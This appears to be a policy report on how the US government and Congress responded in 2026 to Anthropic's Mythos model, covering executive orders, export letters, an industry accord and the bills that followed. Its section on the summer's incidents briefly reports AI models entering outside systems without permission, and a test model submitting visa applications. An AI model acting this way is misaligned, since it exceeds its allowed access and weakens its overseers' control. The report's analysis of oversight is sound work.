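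By early May the White House was considering an order on testing new models. According to the accounting firm EY, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced voluntary agreements with several developers on 5 May for early access to their models. The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that future models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

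The draft order was much milder than Hassett's comparison suggested. It would have let developers choose to give national security agencies access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received them. It had no penalties and ruled out licensing. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May with technology executives present, and some of them were already travelling to Washington when he called off the ceremony.

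*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated they favoured the review. Some of Trump's supporters wanted more than a review, and that week his former adviser Steve Bannon and dozens of other loyalists signed a letter asking him to have powerful models tested and approved before release.

The main opponent was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March. Sacks had reportedly told officials earlier in the week that he would not oppose the order. He then told Trump that voluntary review would become licensing in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, also spoke to Trump in the hours before the ceremony. Semafor reported that the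 opponents found allies in the vice president's office and at the National Economic Council, led by Hassett.

Accounts differ on how much the lobbying mattered. One source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". Trump said he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. Agencies had also been quarrelling over who should lead the testing of models, a role the Commerce Department wanted to keep and the intelligence agencies wanted for themselves. People in the industry asked why the Treasury should be in charge of finding software flaws. According to the trade site PPC Land, Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggested it was because the Treasury was one of the few departments whose cybersecurity staff had survived the administration's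 job cuts.

### What changed in twelve days

Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR compared the draft with the final text and found two notable differences (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The final text also added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult, whereas the draft had named the head of a standards institute within the Commerce Department but not the secretary.

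Sacks dropped his opposition once the review period was cut to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Politico called the change the industry's "latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought that Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war", because Trump had signed practically the same document. The texts support Cooksey because the review survived, although shortening it may well make the tests less thorough.

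The order's full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up the system. They had to develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. A developer can then do three things, all of them optional:

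- ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, though some summaries describe it as ending at public release. The order does not specify how long the partners should have the model before it is released to the public.

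Other parts of the order are compulsory, but only for federal agencies. They had 30 days to start strengthening their computer systems, and the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse through which AI companies and infrastructure operators could find and repair software flaws together. In a separate memorandum on 5 June, the president told the national security agencies to speed up their use of AI.

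Unlike Biden's 2023 order, Trump's requires nothing of developers. But a developer that takes part hands over the model itself, and government experts can learn more from that than from a company's own test results. The new order is also much narrower. Its threshold depends only on a model's hacking ability, and it does not address discrimination or jobs.

### Was Mythos the cause?

Officials tied their actions to Mythos at the time. Bessent called it "very powerful" when he explained the meeting with the banks, and Hassett spoke of a process for "future AIs that also potentially create vulnerabilities". The content of the order is better evidence that Mythos prompted it, because officials can name a popular reason for something they wanted to do anyway. An order inspired by general unease about AI would probably have covered more than hacking. The provision for trusted partners also resembles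 Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had set up eight weeks earlier.

Some evidence suggests that the White House may have acted on AI security even without Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported in early May that the Office of the National Cyber Director had been discussing an AI security framework, which was fairly far along. One of its two sources said this work began before Mythos was released. The administration had also published a cybersecurity strategy in March, and leading developers were already letting the Commerce Department's centre test their models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos, according to tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, so the White House would probably have faced the same problem within weeks even if Anthropic had said nothing.

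Under the framework that Axios described, the Pentagon would have tested AI systems that federal, state and local governments planned to use, whereas the June order deals with models before a developer releases them to anyone outside the government. The report shows that officials were already working on AI security, but not that they were planning a review before release. It also cites only one source, who is anonymous.

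Most likely, Mythos explains the order's timing and its focus on hacking, while much of its content came from older work. Axios noted that many of the ideas under discussion had been in Biden's order. This is close to what Kingdon's theory predicts, except that the proposals had come from the other party.

With Mythos, an American company startled a Republican administration, a combination missing from the comparison between ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The administration directed its response at American developers, as the government had after ChatGPT, but the response was voluntary, and the argument about racing China nearly stopped it. This suggests that the developer's nationality influenced whom the government tried to regulate, and the party in power influenced how hard it tried. However, this is only one case, and the danger was more concrete than in 2023.

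Trump's order followed Mythos about six times as quickly as Biden's had followed ChatGPT. The difference is hard to interpret because Biden's order was far longer and imposed duties on companies, and an order that only invites companies to act takes less time to write.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of the Mythos model with added safeguards. Selected organisations received Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. Another American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use either model, including foreigners living in the United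 States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. It called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to all companies would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*).

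The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. It also cited the department's export regulations, which let officials privately tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Officials had often sent private letters of this kind to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China.

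The new claim was that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software is not an export if the customer does not receive the underlying technology. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. The law firm Mayer Brown accepted that there were grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreigner. A software company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

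On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. The Commerce Department ended the whole restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

Some observers suspected that the administration was using the June letter to punish Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that label unconstitutional. Allies of the administration denied that the letter was related to that dispute. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government could have ended the speculation by publishing its reasons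 and saying whether other companies' models had the same weakness.

The June order has a clause on licensing, under which nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence. The clause does not stop the Commerce Department from using a different law, as Lutnick did ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The summer's incidents and the September accord

During the summer, three leading developers disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models getting into outside organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed their own incidents. Mythos had been a warning about what hackers could do with a model. Nobody had told the models to break in during these incidents, so the political problem widened to include whether companies could control their own systems.

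On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord's language on models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways to the summer's disclosures. That link is plausible because the June order covered what governments and infrastructure operators should do about capable models but had no provisions on developers losing control of them.

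Under the two-page accord, a company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team, and then an independent outside auditor, should check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. The accord creates no legal duties, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

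Musk and Zuckerberg signed the accord four months after helping to stop a voluntary review. They may have changed their minds after the incidents, but the accord also suited them better than the May draft. It asks companies to do more work internally and gives the government no access to a model before release.

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order making "super intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

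### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Bessent as members. The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI.

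The Super Intelligence Force's leaders warned companies that late reporting of incidents "will not be tolerated", after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. They also asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, took charge of building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and other problems. But the meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

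The September accord had no dates, but on 3 December the force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. The companies hire the auditors themselves, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring one by signing a contract before anyone had examined a model.

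### Who is legally bound?

| Action in 2026 | Days after the Mythos announcement | Who is legally bound | Authority | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-access agreements, 5 May | 28 | Nobody; developers volunteered | Agreement with the Commerce Department's centre | Either side stops |
| Order on AI security, 2 June | 56 | Federal agencies | The president's power over the executive branch | A president revokes it |
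| Letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | 66 | Anthropic | Export control law, in a disputed reading | Commerce ended it on 30 June |
| Order on terminology, 29 September | 175 | Federal agencies | The president's power over the executive branch | A president revokes it |
| Accord with six companies, 29 September | 175 | Nobody | The signatures | A company drops out |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | 180 | Officials, but no companies | The president's power to organise advisers | A president dissolves it |
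| Auditor deadline, agreed 3 December | 240 | Nobody | The accord | A company ignores it |

Voluntary measures can still change what companies do. A developer that ignores the accord risks bad publicity and angering the president, and the Fable 5 letter showed developers what an unfriendly Commerce Department might try. But a court could not enforce the accord, and a company that missed the auditor deadline would not break any law.

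### Does a new model need the government's approval?

No American law or order requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Under the June order, the review cannot be interpreted as a licence, and neither the accord nor the task force added an approval step.

In practice, the government decided who could use some models between April and June. In April it stopped Anthropic from widening access to Mythos, which Kahn called a kind of "ad hoc licensing". The European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted access to the same model, and Anthropic told it that this needed the US government's permission, according to CNBC's sources. On 26 June another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that the government knew who the partners were. It described this as a short-term step towards wider release.

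These interventions followed no consistent system. The administration examined OpenAI's expansion of access to GPT-5.5 much less closely than Anthropic's, although the two models had similar abilities. Developers had no published standard to meet and no formal way to appeal. They also could not be sure that a release would stand, since Lutnick acted three days after Fable 5 came out. Most models plainly do not need approval, but a careful company would want to know the government's view before releasing a model with exceptional hacking skills, and would have reason to treat a request to wait as more than a suggestion.

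### Was this a good way to respond?

The administration argues that it can deal with the danger without slowing the industry down. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to strengthen cyber defence while keeping the United States ahead in AI. Vance said in May that the administration was trying to "balance that safety against innovation", and in September he again defended working with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

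Agencies can rewrite a voluntary scheme in weeks if a new model makes it obsolete, and can start one before anyone agrees on a definition that would survive a court challenge. Ferren expects the big American developers to join the review, if only to prevent stricter rules later. Vinh Nguyen, also at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that early access lets the government see what would otherwise be hidden, if both sides treat it as real cooperation.

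Critics of the June order disagree about what is wrong with it. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought it went too far. In Lennett (2026), *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Thierer calls the scheme's "voluntarism" a fiction and warns that officials could use open-ended orders to gain control over other aspects of AI, including what models say.

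The Fable 5 letter gives both of them some support. The agencies had not yet set up the voluntary review when the first alarm after the order came. The government then resorted to compulsion, using a private letter and a legal theory that its own earlier opinions contradicted. In a statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute.

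The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that is critical of the administration, doubts that the government can do the work it has taken on. CISA has lost a third of its staff and has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump took office. The order also does not say what happens if the NSA and a developer still disagree after 30 days. Formally, the developer can go ahead, but after what happened in June it might not dare to. Sacks was able to stop an order with a phone call after leaving his job, and the institute worries that other well-connected people could intervene in the same way when a particular model is under review.

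Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted by PPC Land, thinks a voluntary review also attracts the wrong companies. Developers that already test carefully will take part and gain the government's endorsement, while careless ones can stay away and Chinese ones certainly will. This is a serious weakness if hacking skills like those of Mythos spread to models that anyone can download. Compulsory American rules would cover the careless American companies but would not solve the problem of Chinese ones. The order's work on fixing software is more useful for that, but Ferren warns that even this will be hard because many schools and water companies struggle with basic security and are slow to install fixes.

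The main strength of the administration's response was its speed, and the main weakness was that most of it could end as easily as Biden's order had. Only Congress could give the review a firm legal basis, and by December it had passed no law on frontier models.

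## Why had Congress passed no law on frontier models by December 2026?

On 4 December 2026, 241 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, the United States had no federal law on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious bills that day, and all three were still proposals.

Whether Congress has been slow depends on which AI release the count starts from. The Atomic Energy Act took 360 days from Hiroshima and the law creating NASA took 298 days from Sputnik, so by those standards a law prompted by Mythos would not yet be late. Congress looks slower if the count starts from the release of ChatGPT, which was 1,465 days earlier, about four times as long as the Atomic Energy Act took.

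### The AI laws that did pass

Congress did pass narrower measures in 2025. The table counts days from a bill's first introduction to the president's signature.

| Law | What it does about AI | First introduced | Signed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes | 18 June 2024 | 19 May 2025 | 335 |
| Budget act | Gives the Energy Department $150 million for AI in science, among other spending | 20 May 2025 | 4 July 2025 | 45 |
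| Defence act for 2026 | Sets rules for how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI | 9 June 2025 | 18 December 2025 | 192 |

The Take It Down Act began with an incident in October 2023, when a boy in Aledo, Texas, used an AI app to turn ordinary photographs of 14-year-old Elliston Berry and other girls into fake nudes. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, took up the case and introduced a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the House did not act before the term ended. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the bill in January 2025. Melania Trump campaigned for it, and the House passed it by 409 to 2. It became law 123 days after its reintroduction and about nineteen months after the incident.

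The Act addressed a harm with identifiable victims, which fits Birkland's theory of focusing events. It also placed duties only on people who post the images and on online platforms, not on the companies that build AI models. Platforms must remove the images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Civil liberties groups warned that platforms would take down lawful images too, but no large industry fought the bill.

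The other two laws were big bills with AI clauses. The budget act went through reconciliation, so it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The defence act passes every year, and Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* lists its AI provisions among the few technology measures that Congress advanced that month. None of the three laws governs how a company tests a frontier model or when it may release one.

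### How the 2026 proposals grew stronger

| Date in 2026 | Days after Mythos | Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Before | White House framework | Override many state AI laws and create no new federal rulemaking body |
| 4 June | 58 | Great American AI Act (House draft) | Require outside audits and incident reports within 15 days, and override some state laws for three years |
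| 23 July | 107 | FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Require incident reports within 72 hours and set up a public register of large developers |
| 14 September | 160 | Senate negotiators' draft | Impose a duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state AI laws |
| 2 December | 239 | SAFE AI Act (House draft) | Put government testers inside companies and allow limits on the pace of development |
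| 3 December | 240 | MONITOR Act (Senate bill) | Require approval before a release |

The March framework specified what Congress should leave out of a law. *A view from DC*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that a House draft focused on frontier models would have seemed out of place so soon after the framework if Trump had not changed course on overseeing those models.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published that draft two days after Trump signed the June order. According to LawAI, which studies AI law, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept a bill that preempted state laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities was a reason to support such a bill. Her statement is unusually direct evidence that a legislator sponsored a bill because of an AI milestone, though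 the negotiations were already under way.

The June draft would require large developers to publish and follow plans for preventing catastrophes, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). The auditors would be private "independent verification organisations" licensed by the government. The draft also included a way to stop a release. If an auditor found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it (*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner).

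The FRONTIER Act of July kept the licensed auditors. The bill would set a maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day and let state attorneys general opt in to receive safety reports and help enforce it, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The clearest tightening was in the deadline for reporting incidents, which fell from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The same commentary notes that three of the bill's four definitions of a "critical safety incident" do not require anyone to have been harmed.

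Senators pushed several AI bills in September, after the summer's incidents and new warnings from people inside the industry. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel" (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, prepared a bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI safety bill.

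The Senate negotiators' draft went further than FRONTIER in one respect. It would have imposed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm) and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also have overridden state AI laws.

Democrats produced two more plans on 7 October. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that included a federal role in testing models (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat offered a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

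In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model harder than it already was. Even so, members of Congress were by then discussing powers that the White House's March plan had not included.

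### The December proposals compared

Targeted News Service carried the announcement of the SAFE AI Act's draft text on 2 December, and its article *Sen. Schiff Introduces Major AI Safety Package* (2026) dates the MONITOR Act to the following day. Trahan had meanwhile revised FRONTIER. The comparison below draws mainly on Hashim and colleagues, who favour strong regulation. A dash means they mention no such provision.

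| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R), Don Beyer (D) | Adam Schiff (D) | Lori Trahan (D) |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can block a release | The commerce secretary | A new Commerce Department regulator, by refusing approval | The government, though without binding federal safety standards |
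| Penalties and liability | Civil penalties, and liability for unintended acts of a model against third parties | — | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day in the July version |
| Limits on the pace of development | The regulator could set them | — | — |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Start date | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | — | — |

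The disagreement over who should test models is partly about skill and partly about trust. Supporters of licensed private auditors argue that the necessary tests do not exist yet and that competing firms would develop them. But an auditor that depends on a few large customers may be lenient with them. The July version of FRONTIER would have had Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, report every year on whether the auditors remained independent. SAFE avoids that conflict of interest by using government staff, but the government would have to recruit people whom AI companies also want to hire. SAFE's testers would also examine a model before the company used it internally, which matters because some of the summer's incidents involved unreleased models.

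MONITOR would turn the administration's informal influence over releases in 2026 into a formal licensing system. Developers would then know that they needed permission, which the Fable 5 episode had left unclear, and they would have to wait for it before each release.

SAFE is the first of these bills to deal directly with how fast AI improves. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, require a company to limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the resources it puts into development, and to keep people in charge of the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their own successors. An outright ban would need a definition of AI research that still made sense years later. SAFE instead lets officials decide what to restrict, so they can adjust the limits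 over time but may also choose not to set any.

Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month delay SAFE's biggest problem. A new regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but even if the length of task that models can finish doubled only every six months, it would grow eightfold before most of the law took effect. The emergency power covers part of the gap, but officials would have to recognise an emergency without the testing system meant to detect one.

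The stronger bills also have less visible Republican support. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, while MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER have none. Growing alarm could explain the stronger language, and the sponsors cite the incidents. Democrats had also just won control of the next Congress, which may have encouraged them to write the bills they wanted instead of ones Obernolte would sign on to. The second explanation is an inference from the dates, but it suggests that a stronger bill is not necessarily closer to becoming law.

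### What held the bills up?

#### State laws

The dispute over preemption is the best documented obstacle. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws from the budget act, and the same dispute arose over every broad proposal that followed. Under the June draft, companies would accept federal safety rules in exchange for three years' relief from some state rules. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

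On 16 September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation signed a letter to Senate leaders with Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute, the Institute for Family Studies and others (ARI, 2026). They wanted mandatory standards and independent audits, and asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The Senate negotiators' draft, reported two days earlier, met part of the demand for standards and audits but included the preemption they opposed.

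By December the leading bills no longer overrode stronger state laws. Jacobs described SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), and Maloy was pleased that it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Leaving stronger state laws in place answers the safety groups' objections but removes what companies stood to gain. It may also be why Obernolte is not a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan has said the two are still talking. The gene-splicing bills of 1977 ran into the same difficulty.

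#### The White House

In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. That scepticism and the March advice against a new rulemaking body are documented, but how much they influenced Republican leaders in Congress has to be inferred. Those leaders had an obvious reason to avoid a vote that would divide their members or send the president an unwelcome bill shortly before an election.

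Executive action may also have reduced the pressure for a statute. The June order came two days before the Obernolte-Trahan draft, and the companies signed their safety accord with Trump less than two weeks after the letter to Senate leaders. A member who wanted to wait could argue that the government was already doing something, as opponents of the gene-splicing and cloning bills had argued. There is no strong evidence that anyone dropped a bill for this reason, and the accord did not satisfy the most active sponsors. Seven weeks later, Jacobs promoted SAFE by saying that safety should not depend on a company's promise.

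#### The calendar

Gold expected senators from both parties to introduce a safety bill in mid-September (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). Six days later, Everett and Gold wrote that the window to act before the November elections was "essentially shut" (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). Stanciuc reported that there was no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's, Sanders's or Hawley's bill (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). House Democrats called for Congress to delay its recess and deal with AI first, but Congress passed no law before the election.

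The calendar is therefore a documented obstacle to legislation in the autumn. It explains less of the inaction in the spring and summer, and none of it in 2023, when the next election was more than a year away and Congress spent much of that time in Schumer's private forums. The December bills arrived in the end-of-term rush, when Congress passes many of its laws, but two of them were less than a week old and one was still a discussion draft.

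#### Committees and floor time

FRONTIER went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee on 23 July, and each considers the parts within its own jurisdiction. Beyer said that SAFE's sponsors were also working with the "committees of jurisdiction". It is a reasonable guess that this division of work delayed one or both bills, since each extra committee adds a chair who can demand changes or do nothing.

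Committees were willing to act on AI in general. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. The majority party's leaders were the obstacle for those bills. Leaders also had many proposals to choose from. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Senators who agreed that AI was dangerous were asking their leaders for floor time for a kill switch, a ban, a testing scheme and a duty of care.

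#### Sixty votes

The evidence that the Senate's 60-vote threshold was an obstacle is mostly indirect. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025 and 2026, so a bill with unanimous Republican support would still have needed seven votes from outside the party. But the September bills stalled before a filibuster could matter. The threshold probably influenced the bills earlier, by pushing sponsors to seek a bipartisan bargain, and the bargain they found included preemption.

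Of these obstacles, preemption and White House reluctance seem the most important. They can explain the lack of a law throughout 2026, while the election explains it only in the autumn. They also directly concern the bills' contents. Disputes over committee jurisdiction or floor time are easier to settle once party leaders want a law, as Congress showed in March 2020.

### What can the next Congress do?

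The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed expires then. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day, but they have to collect cosponsors and go through committee again. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that members are already describing their AI plans for the new term.

Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor, taking over from the leaders who left eleven AI bills waiting in September. A united Democratic majority in the House can pass a bill without any Republican votes. Committees can also hold hearings and subpoena companies' records of safety incidents, and the president cannot veto an investigation. Hearings do not bind developers, but they could produce the evidence that a later bill needs.

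The new Senate majority will still need Republican votes to reach 60 unless it changes the filibuster rule, which it could do by simple majority. It could use budget reconciliation to give CAISI more money, but that process is poorly suited to creating a licensing system because Senate rules exclude provisions whose budgetary effect is merely incidental.

Trump can veto any bill, and an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. So a frontier law before 2029 will probably need either his signature or many Republican votes to override him. Further incidents could lead him to sign, since he has already moved from cancelling Biden's rules to signing an accord that mentions possible legislation. He might also sign a law in exchange for preemption, which would reopen the dispute that the December bills had set aside.

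Sponsors could attach AI rules to the annual defence act, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Congress has already enacted an AI law this way over Trump's veto. The defence act for 2021 contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which mostly funded and coordinated federal research. Trump vetoed the defence act over the naming of military bases and the legal protection of internet companies, not over AI, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. Licensing frontier models would attract far more opposition, and members who want the defence budget passed could remove the licensing provision.

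Even if Congress passed a law, its effect would depend heavily on the administration. All three December bills place the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary works for the president. SAFE would allow the secretary to block a dangerous model, but a secretary who thought the danger was exaggerated could choose not to. Most of SAFE's measures would start in July 2028 if Trump signed it in January 2027, and under the next president if he signed it after 20 July 2027.

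## Do US states, the EU and China turn AI advances into law faster than Congress?

China had binding rules on generative AI in force 258 days after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The European Union (EU) signed its AI Act after 561 days, and California signed its first law on frontier models after 1,034. Congress had passed no such law by December 2026. The table counts days from ChatGPT's release and leaves out first hearings because Chinese regulators have no close equivalent.

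| | First proposal on these models | First executive action | First statute signed | Developers' duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 132 | 225 (binding rules) | None devoted to these models | 258 |
| EU | Already under negotiation | 120 (Italy's data regulator restricts ChatGPT) | 561 | 976 |
| California | 287 | 280 (governor's order) | 1,034 | 1,128 |
| US federal government | About 280 (two senators' outline) | 334 (Biden's order) | None after 1,465 | A reporting duty, revoked in 2025 |

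The Chinese rules came from government agencies, so the fairest American comparison is with Biden's executive order. By that comparison, China was about a third faster.

### California: a veto, a report and a milder law

In September 2023 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed that companies test their most advanced models for dangers and tell the state how they would address them. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, cites ChatGPT as a sign of how quickly AI was improving. It was too late in the year to advance a normal bill, so Wiener used an "intent bill", which states a goal so that people can comment on it before the next session.

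Wiener introduced the full version, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024, and the Assembly passed it on 28 August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. That took 203 days, slightly less than usual for a successful California bill. Legislators could not postpone the vote because the session ended on 31 August (Fortune, 2024).

SB 1047 would have made AI developers submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to shut their models down. Developers could have been liable for harm their models caused (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms.

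Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, although a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he asked for rules based on evidence.

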